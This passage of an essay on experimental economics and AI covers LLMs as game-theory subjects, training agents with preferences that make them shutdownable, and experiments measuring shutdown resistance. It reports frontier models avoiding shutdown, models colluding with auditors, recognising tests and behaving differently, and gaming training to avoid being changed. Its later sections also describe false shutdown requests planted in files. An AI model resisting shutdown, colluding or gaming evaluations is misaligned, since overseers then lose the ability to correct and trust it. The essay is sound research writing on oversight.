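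The researchers ran each method only once, so chance may explain part of the difference. The controller also relied on tests that showed whether a program worked, and overseers would not have such tests for the questions that make oversight difficult. Finally, the experiment compares ways of setting rewards but does not test the predicted equilibrium. The theory implies that a solver's good behaviour should break down if the rewards stop changing, and freezing the rewards after a successful run would test this directly.

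### Questions for economists

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of UK AISI's research agenda, asks economists for help with such games. Several of its questions concern assumptions that economists normally take for granted. For example, a standard result on contracts favours paying an agent a fixed share of what he produces when the employer doesn't know everything he could do. But it assumes the agent can't do the kind of severe harm that AI developers worry about. Economists also usually treat a player's preferences as fixed, whereas training can change an AI system's preferences in response to what it does. A system that can tell it is in training may answer in whatever way protects it from being changed.

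Another question is which kind of equilibrium to use. UK AISI suggests that subgame perfection may rule out too many equilibria, because AI systems may be able to show each other their code and so commit credibly to plans that a person could only promise to follow. Such commitments could help an auditor and a solver collude, and proposals in which one model checks another usually depend on the two not colluding.

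UK AISI also asks whether other models of bounded rationality predict different equilibria in debate. Theorists of debate usually limit how much computation the players can do, but assume they make the best use of it. Economists could try level-k or quantal response models instead. Quantal response seems especially relevant to prover-estimator debate, where a wrong answer at the start can reduce the prover's payoff only slightly. The model would predict many such errors, even from a prover that argued well in the later rounds.

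## 2023 to 2026: AI models as players in economic games

Training models to play a game is slow and can fail for reasons that are hard to separate, as Guan and Hou found with prover-estimator debate. Describing a game to an already trained model and asking for its move takes seconds, and since 2023 researchers have done this with many of the games that economists used to run on students. Some wanted a cheap substitute for human subjects. John Horton, for example, found that OpenAI's GPT-3 reproduced well-known results from dictator games. Alignment researchers want to learn about the models themselves, and it is an open question whether a method built around paying people can help them do that.

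### Can a prompt pay anyone?

Smith made his subjects' motives known by paying them. Researchers who study language models usually only state the payoffs in the prompt, the text the model responds to. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 published studies of this kind. Four described a hypothetical payment, two did so for only some of their tasks, and six did not describe one.

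This looks like a return to Thurstone's imaginary hats and shoes. Wallis and Friedman dismissed such answers because a person can't know how he would actually choose. That objection is weaker for a language model, because a model that sets prices for a company does so by reading a description and producing text, as it does in an experiment. Its experimental answer is therefore closer to its ordinary behaviour than a student's guess about which hats he would choose is to what he buys. But the answer doesn't show that the stated payoffs motivated the model, and Smith's precepts help explain why.

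Nonsatiation requires that subjects always want more of the reward. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o that each point in a game was worth 50 cents, then $50, then $5,000, and its behaviour hardly changed. Such a response to a ten-thousandfold increase in stakes would be remarkable evidence about people's motives, but for a model it may only mean that nothing was at stake at any of the three values.

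Saliency seems easier to arrange. The prompt can explain how each choice affects the payoffs, and researchers can ask the model comprehension questions, as Wang and her colleagues did. But the model can answer those questions correctly even if the payoffs don't influence its choice.

Dominance requires rewards to outweigh the subject's other motives. Developers train models to be helpful and harmless, and a prompt offering points may not override that training. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated almost every time the other player had cooperated first, even though the researchers had told it to be purely self-interested and defecting would have earned it more. Sellers in Smith's experiments had also ignored an instruction to accept a price at which they earned nothing.

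Privacy is easier to maintain with models than with people. A model has only its training and the prompt to draw on, and separate conversations need not share memory, so experimenters can rule out grudges from outside the game. But tests of game theory usually have to reveal both players' payoffs, and once a model has the other player's payoffs, its trained habits of kindness can affect its choice.

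A student who earns $20 in a market experiment presumably has the same preferences the next day, but rewarding a model in training changes its weights. This can create a lasting tendency, which a prompt can't do, but the experimenter doesn't know exactly which tendency he has created. Suppose he rewards a model for cooperating in a hundred Prisoner's Dilemmas. The model might learn to value the other player's payoff, to cooperate in games that look like these, or to pick the first option if that was always the cooperative one, and all three would earn the same reward.

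Experimenters can therefore use stated payoffs to test whether a model given a goal can work out a best reply, and how its choices change with the payoffs. They can use training to test what behaviour a given reward produces. Smith's payment schedules gave subjects a known preference without otherwise changing them, and neither method does that for a model.

### Ten rounds with GPT-4

In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had several models play two-player games for ten rounds against each other, against simple programmed strategies and against people. GPT-4, the strongest of the models at first, did well in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can score well by pursuing its own interest. If the other player defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, much like the grim strategy.

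GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 faced a program that alternated between the two options, it kept choosing its own favourite. It coordinated better when asked to predict the other player's move before choosing. So GPT-4 could predict the other player's behaviour but did not reliably use the prediction. This is a different failure from the limited reasoning in Nagel's guessing game.

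### A preference for cooperation, or a rule?

Lu and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's preferences by giving it an experiment that Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger had run with 112 people. The experiment had 18 scenarios, made up of three games with six payoff tables each. GPT-4o went through all 18 in each of 50 sessions, with a separate conversation for each scenario. It made choices for both roles and predicted what other participants would do.

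One game was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. Another was a trust game, in which the first player can invest money that grows, and the second player then returns some of it or keeps it all. In the third, a version of the ultimatum game, the first player offers either an even split or one that favours himself. Lu and colleagues report these averages:

| | People | GPT-4o |
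|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% |
| Cooperates after the other cooperates | 31% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other defects | 6% | 2% |
| Invests in the trust game | 44% | 97% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% |
| Offers an even split | 51% | 96% |
| Accepts an uneven split | 91% | 92% |

GPT-4o also responded less to payoffs than people did. When a player facing a cooperator could earn 90 points by defecting or 45 by cooperating, 15% of people cooperated, while GPT-4o did so 90% of the time. When the payoffs were 80 and 75, the rates were 50% and 98%. GPT-4o did respond to payoffs in the ultimatum game, where it accepted 20 points out of 100 in 96% of sessions but 15 points in only 54%. It almost always returned cooperation itself, but expected about two thirds of other players to do so. People's expectations of others were close to what people did.

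To summarise these choices, the researchers added one term to Fehr and Schmidt's formula:

*U* = (1 − *k*) × (own payoff, given beliefs about the other player) + *k* × (own payoff if the other player used the same strategy) − *a* × (amount behind) − *b* × (amount ahead)

All the amounts are averages over the ways the game might go. The weight *a* measures envy and *b* measures guilt. The new weight *k* is called "Kantian" after Immanuel Kant's idea that one should act as one would want everyone to act. Lu and colleagues then assumed logit errors, as in quantal response equilibrium, and found the weights that best fit the choices.

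Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, a policy proposal by three members of the same team, cite different estimates:

| | People | GPT-4o, Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt (*b*) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Envy (*a*) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Kantian weight (*k*) | 0.10 | 0.05 | about 0 |

The proposal cites a 2025 version of the work, which may account for the difference. Both sets of estimates give GPT-4o a much higher guilt weight than people have, but they differ on envy, and the lower envy estimate fits the published choices better. In the ultimatum game, refusing left both players with 10 points. With an envy weight of 0.18, accepting 20 points when the other player gets 80 is worth 20 − 0.18 × 60, or 9.2. That is less than the 10 points from refusing, so GPT-4o should usually have refused this split, but it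 almost always accepted.

Even the guilt estimate is less informative than it looks. Leaving aside the Kantian weight, a second player who sees the other cooperate should cooperate too if

*R* ≥ *T* − *b*(*T* − *S*), or *b* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *S*)

Across the six Prisoner's Dilemmas, this threshold ranges from 0.08 to 0.56. A person with a guilt weight of 0.24 would cooperate in some but not others. A player with any weight above 0.56 would cooperate in all six, but so would a player that ignored payoffs and followed a rule to return cooperation. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may be applying a fixed rule, and they treat their estimates as describing its behaviour, not its true preferences. Payoff tables with a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9 could help separate the two explanations, because a player with a guilt weight of 0.61 should then defect.

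### The same payoffs in different words

The figures in the first table came from instructions that the researchers had reworded for a machine. When they gave GPT-4o the original instructions for human subjects, with the same payoffs, it cooperated 95% of the time after the other player defected, compared with 2% with the reworded version. Lu and colleagues call the two patterns qualitatively similar, since GPT-4o is very cooperative in both. But much of the theory of repeated games depends on whether players punish defection, because a player who cooperates with defectors invites exploitation.

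Wording affects people too, as the Community Game and the Wall Street Game showed, but seldom this much. Wang and colleagues tested such effects systematically on four models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller ones, Llama and Qwen. In one set of tasks, each model divided 100 points between two accounts, or between itself and another player, 25 times at different exchange rates. The researchers scored the choices for consistency, with 1 meaning that a single utility function could explain all of them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek averaged at least 0.99, whereas averages in comparable studies of people ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

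Telling the models to act as, say, a mathematician did not affect their consistency but changed their preferences in other games. Switching from open answers to multiple choice changed all four models' answers in about half of those games. Andreoni and Miller had found that people pursue different goals in an orderly way. The larger models were also orderly, but the goal they appeared to pursue depended on the prompt, so an estimate of GPT-4o's preferences is an estimate for GPT-4o with a particular prompt.

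### Fifty sessions are not fifty subjects

When 50 people play a game, the differences between them indicate how much another person might differ. Running 50 sessions with GPT-4o is more like asking one person the same questions 50 times and erasing his memory each time. The standard error of 0.014 on GPT-4o's guilt weight reflects chance variation in its answers. More sessions would shrink that error, but they wouldn't show how the result would change with other models or other wordings of the game.

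Researchers choose how much a model's answers vary by setting its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words. At zero, it gives nearly the same answer every time. Of the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, three used a temperature of 0, five used 1, one used 0.7, and two tried several values. Only four reported how often models failed to give a usable answer. A better sample would include many models and many wordings of each game, and treat each combination of model and wording as one observation.

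Famous games cause a further problem because language models learn from text that includes game theory textbooks and reports of experiments. A model might offer half in the ultimatum game because it has learned that people do. Just as Gode and Sunder compared human traders with random ones, researchers need to compare language models with a player that only reproduces published results. GPT-4o cooperated three times as often as van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects, so it was not simply copying them, but it could have learned from other texts that cooperation is the approved answer. Generating new games by computer, as Zhu and colleagues did for people, makes memorised answers less useful. Renaming the options is a weaker safeguard, because the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to recognise.

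Results about AI models also go out of date, whereas what Dresher and Flood saw in 1950 still holds for people. Two later OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, behaved almost the opposite of GPT-4o in the same games. These are small "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Lu and colleagues, they hardly ever cooperated and predicted little cooperation from others. In the ultimatum game they accepted every uneven split and almost never offered an even one, as backward induction predicts for selfish players. Both models date from 2025 and are now old too, so these results don't show how current models play, but they do show that GPT-4o's kindness was not a general feature of language models.

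A model that researchers build themselves would change only if they changed it. *A taxonomy of AI experiments* (Alekseev and Strobel, 2026) makes a related distinction, sorting experiments in which people interact with AI into four types. In "conceptual" experiments the AI is only a label, and in "stylized" ones researchers build it for the study. "Quasi-natural" experiments bring an existing system into a controlled setting, and "natural" ones study it where people normally use it. Each step makes the AI more realistic but gives researchers less control over it. Johnson and his colleagues' bargaining computer was stylized, since they had programmed it to play the equilibrium. The taxonomy excludes experiments in which AI systems only play each other, but the same trade-off applies there. GPT-4o is more realistic than a model built for one study, but only OpenAI knows exactly how it was trained.

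Wang and colleagues base their guidelines on the rules for human experiments, including neutral wording, worked examples and checks of understanding. They also warn about demand effects, which arise when subjects try to do what the experimenter seems to want. This is probably a bigger problem with AI assistants, which are trained to please the user, than with student subjects.

### Training a chosen preference

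Lu and colleagues also tried to give GPT-4o new preferences by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They made a self-interested version, which was meant to maximize only its own payoff, and a moral version, which was meant to put equal weight on its own payoff and on what it would get if the other player acted the same way (*k* = 0.5). For each version, they used the formula to calculate worked solutions to 400 Prisoner's Dilemmas and trained the model to imitate them, without using a reward.

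In one example, mutual cooperation pays 81 each, mutual defection pays 38 each, and a lone defector gets 90 while the cooperator gets 34. The solution assumes that the second player cooperates 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% after defection. A self-interested first player then expects

cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2

defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7

so he cooperates. When he moves second he always defects.

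Fitting the formula to the trained models' choices in the original 18 scenarios gave:

| | Self-interested: target | Self-interested: estimate | Moral: target | Moral: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt (*b*) | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Envy (*a*) | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Kantian weight (*k*) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

Most of the weights moved towards their targets, and the moral version's Kantian weight came close to its target. But much of the guilt remained, and the self-interested version became more Kantian than GPT-4o was before training.

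Its choices suggest why. It always defected when moving second, as intended, but cooperated when moving first in all six Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the table where defecting against a cooperator pays 90 instead of 45, it predicted that the other player would cooperate about half the time whichever move it made. Given that prediction, cooperating was worth 27.5 points and defecting about 50. The researchers had picked most of the training examples from games where a self-interested player would choose differently from an altruistic or envious one, and in many of those games cooperating first was the best move. The model seems to have learned "cooperate first, defect second" instead of the payoff calculation, even though the training solutions contained every step of it.

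### Do trained preferences carry over?

Chen and colleagues report that the moral version also did better on some safety tests unrelated to games. Its score for resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to give harmful answers, rose from 0.22 to 0.84, compared with 0.88 for OpenAI's o1, which had dedicated safety training. On questions about social groups where the text gives the answer, its accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.97. It also became slightly less likely to refuse harmless requests, but it invented facts as often as before.

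It is surprising that training on 400 payoff tables could do this. The moral content may be responsible, or training on careful step-by-step answers may have changed how the model responds to any unusual request. The self-interested version, which had the same kind of training without the moral content, is the natural comparison. If it improved as much, Kantian preferences would not explain the improvement.

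Tests closer to the theory were less encouraging. In one, the models considered a driverless car that can either stay on course and kill ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its one passenger. Between 74% and 79% of people said swerving was the moral choice. Both trained versions and the original GPT-4o gave that answer every time, so the answers could not show whether training had given the versions different preferences.

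The two versions did differ in their willingness to buy such cars, which they rated from 0 to 100 in scenarios where they were riding with a relative or a coworker. For a car that saves the most lives, the moral version's average rating was about 66 in both cases, while the self-interested version's was 20 with a relative and 87.5 with a coworker. Lu and colleagues interpret the self-interested version's ratings as self-interest responding to personal stakes. But a self-interested passenger should want a car that protects its passengers, and the self-interested version rated that car at 0 with a relative and about 1 with a coworker.

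In the last test, two copies of a model sold competing products for 300 rounds. The equilibrium price for a single round is 1.47, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit is 1.93. The researchers used two prompts, and the prices below are averages over the last 20 rounds of three runs:

| Both sellers | Prompt stresses long-run profit | Prompt stresses undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
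| Self-interested version | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| Moral version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral version charged the least under both prompts. Lu and colleagues suggest that moral preferences may favour competition, but their formula implies the opposite. A Kantian seller asks what he would earn if the other seller charged the same price, and he would earn the most at 1.93. The formula gives no weight to customers, who would be worse off at that price, because they are not players in this game. With *k* = 0.5, the equilibrium price for a single round is about 1.71, compared with 1.47 for self-interested sellers. Repeating the game allows many other prices, but it gives no reason to expect moral sellers to charge less than selfish ones. The preference that the researchers tried to train therefore does not explain the low prices.

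### Certifying models with games

Chen and colleagues want regulators to use such games to certify AI systems before companies deploy them. An accredited evaluator would choose games that match the legal concern, such as a pricing game for competition law or a trust game for a system that manages other people's money. The evaluator would estimate the model's preferences, compare them with people's, and then test the model in simulated markets and institutions. The company would give the evaluator access to the model without publishing its code or weights. Chen and colleagues compare this to stress tests for banks, in which regulators check whether a bank would survive a crisis without knowing everything its managers believe.

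Companies would have a reason to take part. In the lighter version of the scheme, a company that disclosed information about its training rewards, passed the tests and documented them would be presumed not negligent if its model later caused harm, although a court could still find otherwise. In the stricter version, companies would have to insure high-impact systems, and insurers would presumably demand certificates. Each certificate would cover a particular model, prompt, set of tools and use, and would expire when any of these changed. These limits are sensible because models are sensitive to wording and are replaced quickly, but they could make certification expensive.

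A company might also train its model to recognise the famous games and play them fairly. Chen and colleagues propose varying the payoffs and descriptions so widely that nobody could prepare for all of them. They add that a model which plays fair whatever the payoffs would reveal its training, and that the law should treat test detection like the devices some carmakers used to cheat on emissions tests. Their method would expose a model that follows a crude rule, but not one that responds to payoffs as a decent person would whenever it recognises a test and behaves differently in actual use.

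The more basic objection is that preferences fitted to a few games may not predict behaviour elsewhere, even if nobody cheats. Chen and colleagues accept that a behavioural profile is useful only if it predicts behaviour in new settings. They cite the transfer results as early evidence that it can, and call for tests on new games. But they also describe GPT-4o's choices as robust to wording, which is hard to reconcile with the 2% and 95% figures under different instructions. They say that other frontier models behaved similarly, which is hard to reconcile with the selfish play of o3-mini and o4-mini. They also report that the self-interested sellers settled at the monopoly price, whereas the later paper reports prices well below it.

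A fairer test would be to estimate a model's weights from some games and publish predictions for others before the model plays them. The predictions should have to beat simple rules such as "always cooperate", which would have described GPT-4o's first moves almost perfectly. When Blanco, Engelmann and Normann ran a similar test on people, the weights predicted the behavior of groups better than that of individuals. Group predictions are often enough for economists, but certifying a single model requires individual predictions, which worked poorly for people.

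## 2024 to 2026: A shutdown proposal shows where AI subjects differ from people

Chen and colleagues wanted to measure a model's preferences and then decide whether it was safe to deploy. The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead describes preferences that would make an AI agent safe to switch off, and then asks how to train an agent that has them.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) tries to solve the shutdown problem, which is how to build useful agents that don't resist shutdown. Resisting shutdown would serve almost any goal, because an agent can usually do more to achieve its goal while it is running. Thornley calls his proposal a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed both to give an agent the goals they intended and to make it averse to resisting shutdown.

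### An agent that doesn't mind when it stops

Suppose an agent scores every possible run, and a short run and a long run both score 10, so the agent doesn't care which it gets. If the long run improves to 10.1, the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown. If the short run improves instead, the agent may try to get itself switched off, perhaps by behaving badly. Exact ties are rare, so such an agent will nearly always care when it stops. Two theorems, one of them Thornley's, extend this result to any agent with complete preferences, which roughly means that a small improvement to one of two equally good options always breaks the tie.

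Thornley therefore wants agents with incomplete preferences. He defines preference only by behaviour, so an agent that always chooses one option prefers it, and an agent that chooses at random has no preference. For example, he might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No set of scores can represent this, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint, and those would need different scores. Similarly, his agent would have preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad they were. He calls this condition POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories".

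A traditional objection is that such agents are easy to exploit. Someone with mint chocolate chip might swap it for pistachio, then swap that for plain mint, and end up worse off than he started. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it.

In practice an agent can seldom choose the length of its run, but it may be able to change the odds. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give the example of a model summarising a legal case. It can spend time on a script that makes early shutdown less likely, at some cost to the quality of its work:

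| | Leave the odds alone | Write the script |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 65% | 25% |
| Score if shutdown is early | 3 | 1 |
| Score if shutdown is late | 9 | 7 |
| Average score | 5.10 | 5.50 |

An agent that maximises its average score writes the script. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each possible length of time before shutdown. If shutdown is early, 3 is better than 1, and if it is late, 9 is better than 7, so the agent does not try to change the odds of an early shutdown. It behaves like a person who is certain he cannot affect his chance of dying at any given moment.

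POST alone doesn't imply this. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) adds three main conditions. First, an agent that has no preference between two prospects must be unwilling to give anything up to shift probability from one to the other, just as someone who lets a coin decide has no reason to give anything up to bias it. Second, the agent must never pick an option when it prefers another available one. Third, for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent must have a way of allowing it that is at least as good at every possible run length and better at one of them.

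The condition that resisting shutdown must involve some sacrifice seems the weakest. If the easiest way to finish a task also happened to disable the off switch, an agent with these preferences would disable it. The proposal has a similar gap for agents that create other agents. In a discussion of their paper, Cullen and colleagues accept that an agent would create others if that looked worthwhile at every run length, and that the new agents might resist shutdown. They reply that exact copies would share the original's preferences, and that the original wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing.

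### Rewarding random choices

Thornley and colleagues tested whether they could use a reward to train these preferences into very simple agents, which moved around a small grid collecting coins. In the main example, a run lasted four steps unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The most valuable coin the agent could reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

The researchers grouped the runs into series of 64. In the *i*th run of a series, a coin of value *c* earned

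0.9^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/2) × *c*/*m*

where *N* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this run length in the series, and *m* is the most it could have collected in a run of this length. Suppose an agent has chosen the long run three times in a row. In the fourth run, collecting everything available earns 0.85 if it chooses the long run again and 1.17 if it chooses the short one.

The agent can't remember earlier runs or tell which run of the series it is in, so it can't take turns and can vary the length only by choosing at random. For an agent that always collects everything available, the formula gives these average totals over a series:

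| Share of long runs | Total reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 66.9 |
| 70% | 67.6 |
| 90% | 53.4 |
| 100% | 18.8 |

The reward strongly discourages an agent from always choosing the same length. Thornley and colleagues also state a theorem that any policy earning the highest possible reward is as random as possible. This doesn't seem quite right with their own settings, where choosing the longer run 70% of the time earns slightly more than choosing it half the time. The reward for a neglected length grows so large late in a long series that neglecting it somewhat increases the total. The difference is tiny, so the reward hardly distinguishes even odds from moderately uneven ones, which is the same complaint Harrison made about payoffs in auctions.

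The researchers measured two things. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ *P*(*l*) × log₂ *P*(*l*)

where *P*(*l*) is the probability of a run of length *l*. With two lengths it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, counting only what it could have reached in a run of the length it chose. They trained ten agents with the new reward and ten with an ordinary one:

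| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| New reward | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The training worked, but this definition of usefulness ignores the reward an agent loses by choosing at random. An agent that always chooses the long run can collect a coin worth 3 every time, while one that chooses at random averages 2.5. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this loss has no upper limit. If the better coin were worth 100, the random agent would average 51 instead of 100 and could still get the maximum usefulness score. He compares the random agent to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes. The man overlooks that paying affects whether he goes to jail, just as the agent overlooks that it could make its run longer.

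This is a fair account of the drawback, but the proposal can't work without it. An agent that lengthens its run whenever this raises its score has a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues also expect deployed agents to face uncertain prospects like those in the legal example, where an agent with these preferences would leave the odds alone rather than toss a coin, and loses 0.4 points. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that this is likely.

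Developers also won't know the best possible score for every run length, so the researchers tried leaving out the division by *m*. They kept one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's from 0.1 to 10, and neutrality stayed above 0.5 throughout. However, an agent can choose the same length 89% of the time and still have a neutrality score of 0.5.

### From grids to language models

Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, then trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. Networks trained with the new reward scored 0.74 for usefulness, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for those trained in the ordinary way. The researchers suggest that random choices kept the networks from learning the training grids too closely.

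They also trained four language models, small by current standards, on 2,048 prompts. A typical prompt asked the model to choose when to be shut down and whether to deliver a stronger or weaker piece of work. In October 2026 the researchers reported that the order of the options had partly caused their earlier results. For example, a model that always picks the first option seems to choose shutdown times at random if the experimenter shuffles the options. The researchers reran the experiments with bigger models, shuffled the options and had the models do some reasoning before each answer. In the new experiments, nearly all the randomness remained even when the order stayed the same.

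The main test used new prompts like the legal example, in which the model could sacrifice quality to make a longer run more likely. A follow-up used prompts where this raised the average score only slightly. The table shows how often the models paid to change the odds:

| | Neutrality, new reward | Paid, ordinary reward | Paid, new reward | Paid for small gain, ordinary reward | Paid for small gain, new reward |
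|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.76 | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.65 | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.88 | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

All four models moved in the predicted direction. Two results count against the explanation that the training just made every choice more random. Randomness would push the rates towards 50%, but two of the models went slightly below 50% when the gain was small. The models also still changed the odds at least 95% of the time when doing so improved their work at a given run length. However, the researchers designed the follow-up after noticing that the effect was largest for small gains.

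The theory predicts that the models should never pay, but every model paid at least 45% of the time. The most informative result is from gpt-oss-20b, which paid three times out of four even though its neutrality was close to 0.90, the average score for perfectly random choices with only eight answers per prompt. If it had no preference about shutdown times, it must have violated one of the other conditions, perhaps by paying to change the odds between options it would choose between at random. Or it may have learned to choose at random only on prompts like those in training, which offered guaranteed outcomes rather than odds. Thornley and colleagues had already proposed testing the other conditions directly on language models, which would help distinguish these explanations.

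### A preference no student has

Smith's subjects already wanted money when they arrived, but these researchers had to create the preference they needed. Creating preferences makes it possible to test Thornley's argument, which nobody could have tested on people because no payment schedule could give a student incomplete preferences about the length of his life.

But the training rewards random choices, and Thornley defines a lack of preference as choosing at random, so a successfully trained model satisfies the definition almost automatically. A man who doesn't care which of two routes he takes to work makes the same choices as one whose employer pays him to vary them, even if the second man strongly prefers one route. The two men may act differently when someone offers to reserve a route for a small fee. The tests in which models could pay to change the odds are therefore better evidence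 than the neutrality scores.

Researchers can also collect large amounts of data more easily from AI subjects than from people. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Dal Bó and Fréchette had to pool 15 papers to get data on that scale.

Experimenters can also put an AI in the same situation again without it remembering the first time. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley also co-authored, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of programming work. In recordings of real developers' conversations, each of seven models received six differently worded requests at the same points in the same conversations, whereas a person who had seen one wording would recognise the next.

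Finally, experimenters can look inside a simple AI subject. The grid agents stored their whole policy in a table, so the researchers could calculate neutrality exactly from the probability of each move. Johnson and his colleagues could only record which sums their human bargainers asked to see. Nobody can read a large neural network this way, even though all its numbers are available. Thornley writes that one reason developers might fail to align an agent is that they can't check what it has learned. Cullen and colleagues had to estimate the language models' neutrality from repeated answers, much as they would have with people.

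### When the test looks like a test

Levitt and List thought that people in a laboratory might look kinder than they are because they know they are in an experiment. An AI agent that acts to preserve its goals has a stronger reason to behave well when it recognises a test, because developers may retrain it if it fails. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Such figures can include only the awareness that researchers detect.

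Biyani and colleagues used the developers' conversations partly to make their tests harder to recognise. They asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test:

| | Before the shutdown request | With the shutdown request |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (standard programming tasks) | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (standard command-line tasks) | 0.97 | 0.98 |
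| Real developers' conversations | 0.43 | 0.79 |

Much of what revealed the test was the request itself. However, the same judges gave genuine transcripts from a separate collection an average score of 0.81, so a score of 0.79 doesn't make the altered conversations more suspicious than real ones. Requests near the end of a conversation were harder to recognise than early ones, perhaps because the judges had seen more ordinary work before reaching them. But these scores reflect only what the judges noticed. The model being tested may notice something they miss, or it may recognise a test and behave no differently.

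### Stronger agents and rare failures

Economists tested theories about people on people. Thornley's shutdown proposal is meant for agents that could copy themselves to other computers or manipulate their overseers, but it was tested on agents that move around a grid and can do neither. Thornley and colleagues write that "each difference between these two settings is a limitation of our work".

Stronger agents might fit the theory better or worse. Thornley and colleagues expect training to teach such agents not to give anything up to bias their own coins, in which case the language models' failures might disappear. But stronger agents would also be better at finding ways to resist shutdown without giving anything up.

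Experiments with existing models show no simple link between capability and resistance to shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues gave models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed to comply with at most 0.3% of requests to stop in any of the three sets of tasks, while the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 11.7% in one set. The two experiments are hard to compare because Biyani and colleagues explicitly told the models to stop and let them check a digital signature on the request.

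Averages are also less informative here than in most economic experiments. An auction still works if one bidder in a thousand misunderstands it, but a good average result is not reassuring if one agent in a thousand refuses to shut down while doing serious harm.

Fable 5 complied with all 3,000 requests on the command-line tasks, but these weren't independent trials because they came from only 50 tasks. Even if they had been independent, the result would only show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate was below about one in 1,000, which allows almost 1,000 failures in a million requests. A small change in conditions also mattered far more than sampling error. In an earlier version of the test without signatures, Fable 5 failed to stop after 23% of requests on the same tasks.

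Some of these refusals were reasonable, because anyone could have written an unsigned request. Biyani and colleagues also hid false requests in files that the models had to read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 false requests, and Fable 5 stopped for one. Gemini had ignored only 4% of genuine unsigned requests on these tasks, so a test with genuine requests alone would have ranked it well above Fable 5 and would not have shown how easily a stranger could stop it.

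Tests of this kind miss some failures. An agent that talked its operator out of ever requesting a shutdown would pass them all. The models were also pursuing goals from their instructions, and might resist more when pursuing harmful goals acquired in training. Biyani and colleagues suggest deliberately training models to have such goals, and searching automatically for false requests that agents accept.

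### Do experiments on today's models count?

Cullen and colleagues write that experiments are also beginning to support the concern about resistance to shutdown. They say that today's agents are too weak to be an immediate threat, and call their own results "some early evidence" that companies could train agents to be useful and easy to shut down.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but calls the evidence "a far cry from the empirical grounding needed" to show that future agents would resist when their actions threatened a catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues' study tested only one task, solving maths problems, in which nothing harmful was at stake. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4, which accounted for most of the resistance that remained. Researchers at Google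 DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

The later tests weaken some of these objections. Biyani and colleagues used three sets of tasks and unambiguous requests, and some models carried on even after checking the signature. In the developers' conversations, 61% of the failures followed a successful check. But the models complied with all but 1.4% of requests there, and again no catastrophe was at stake.

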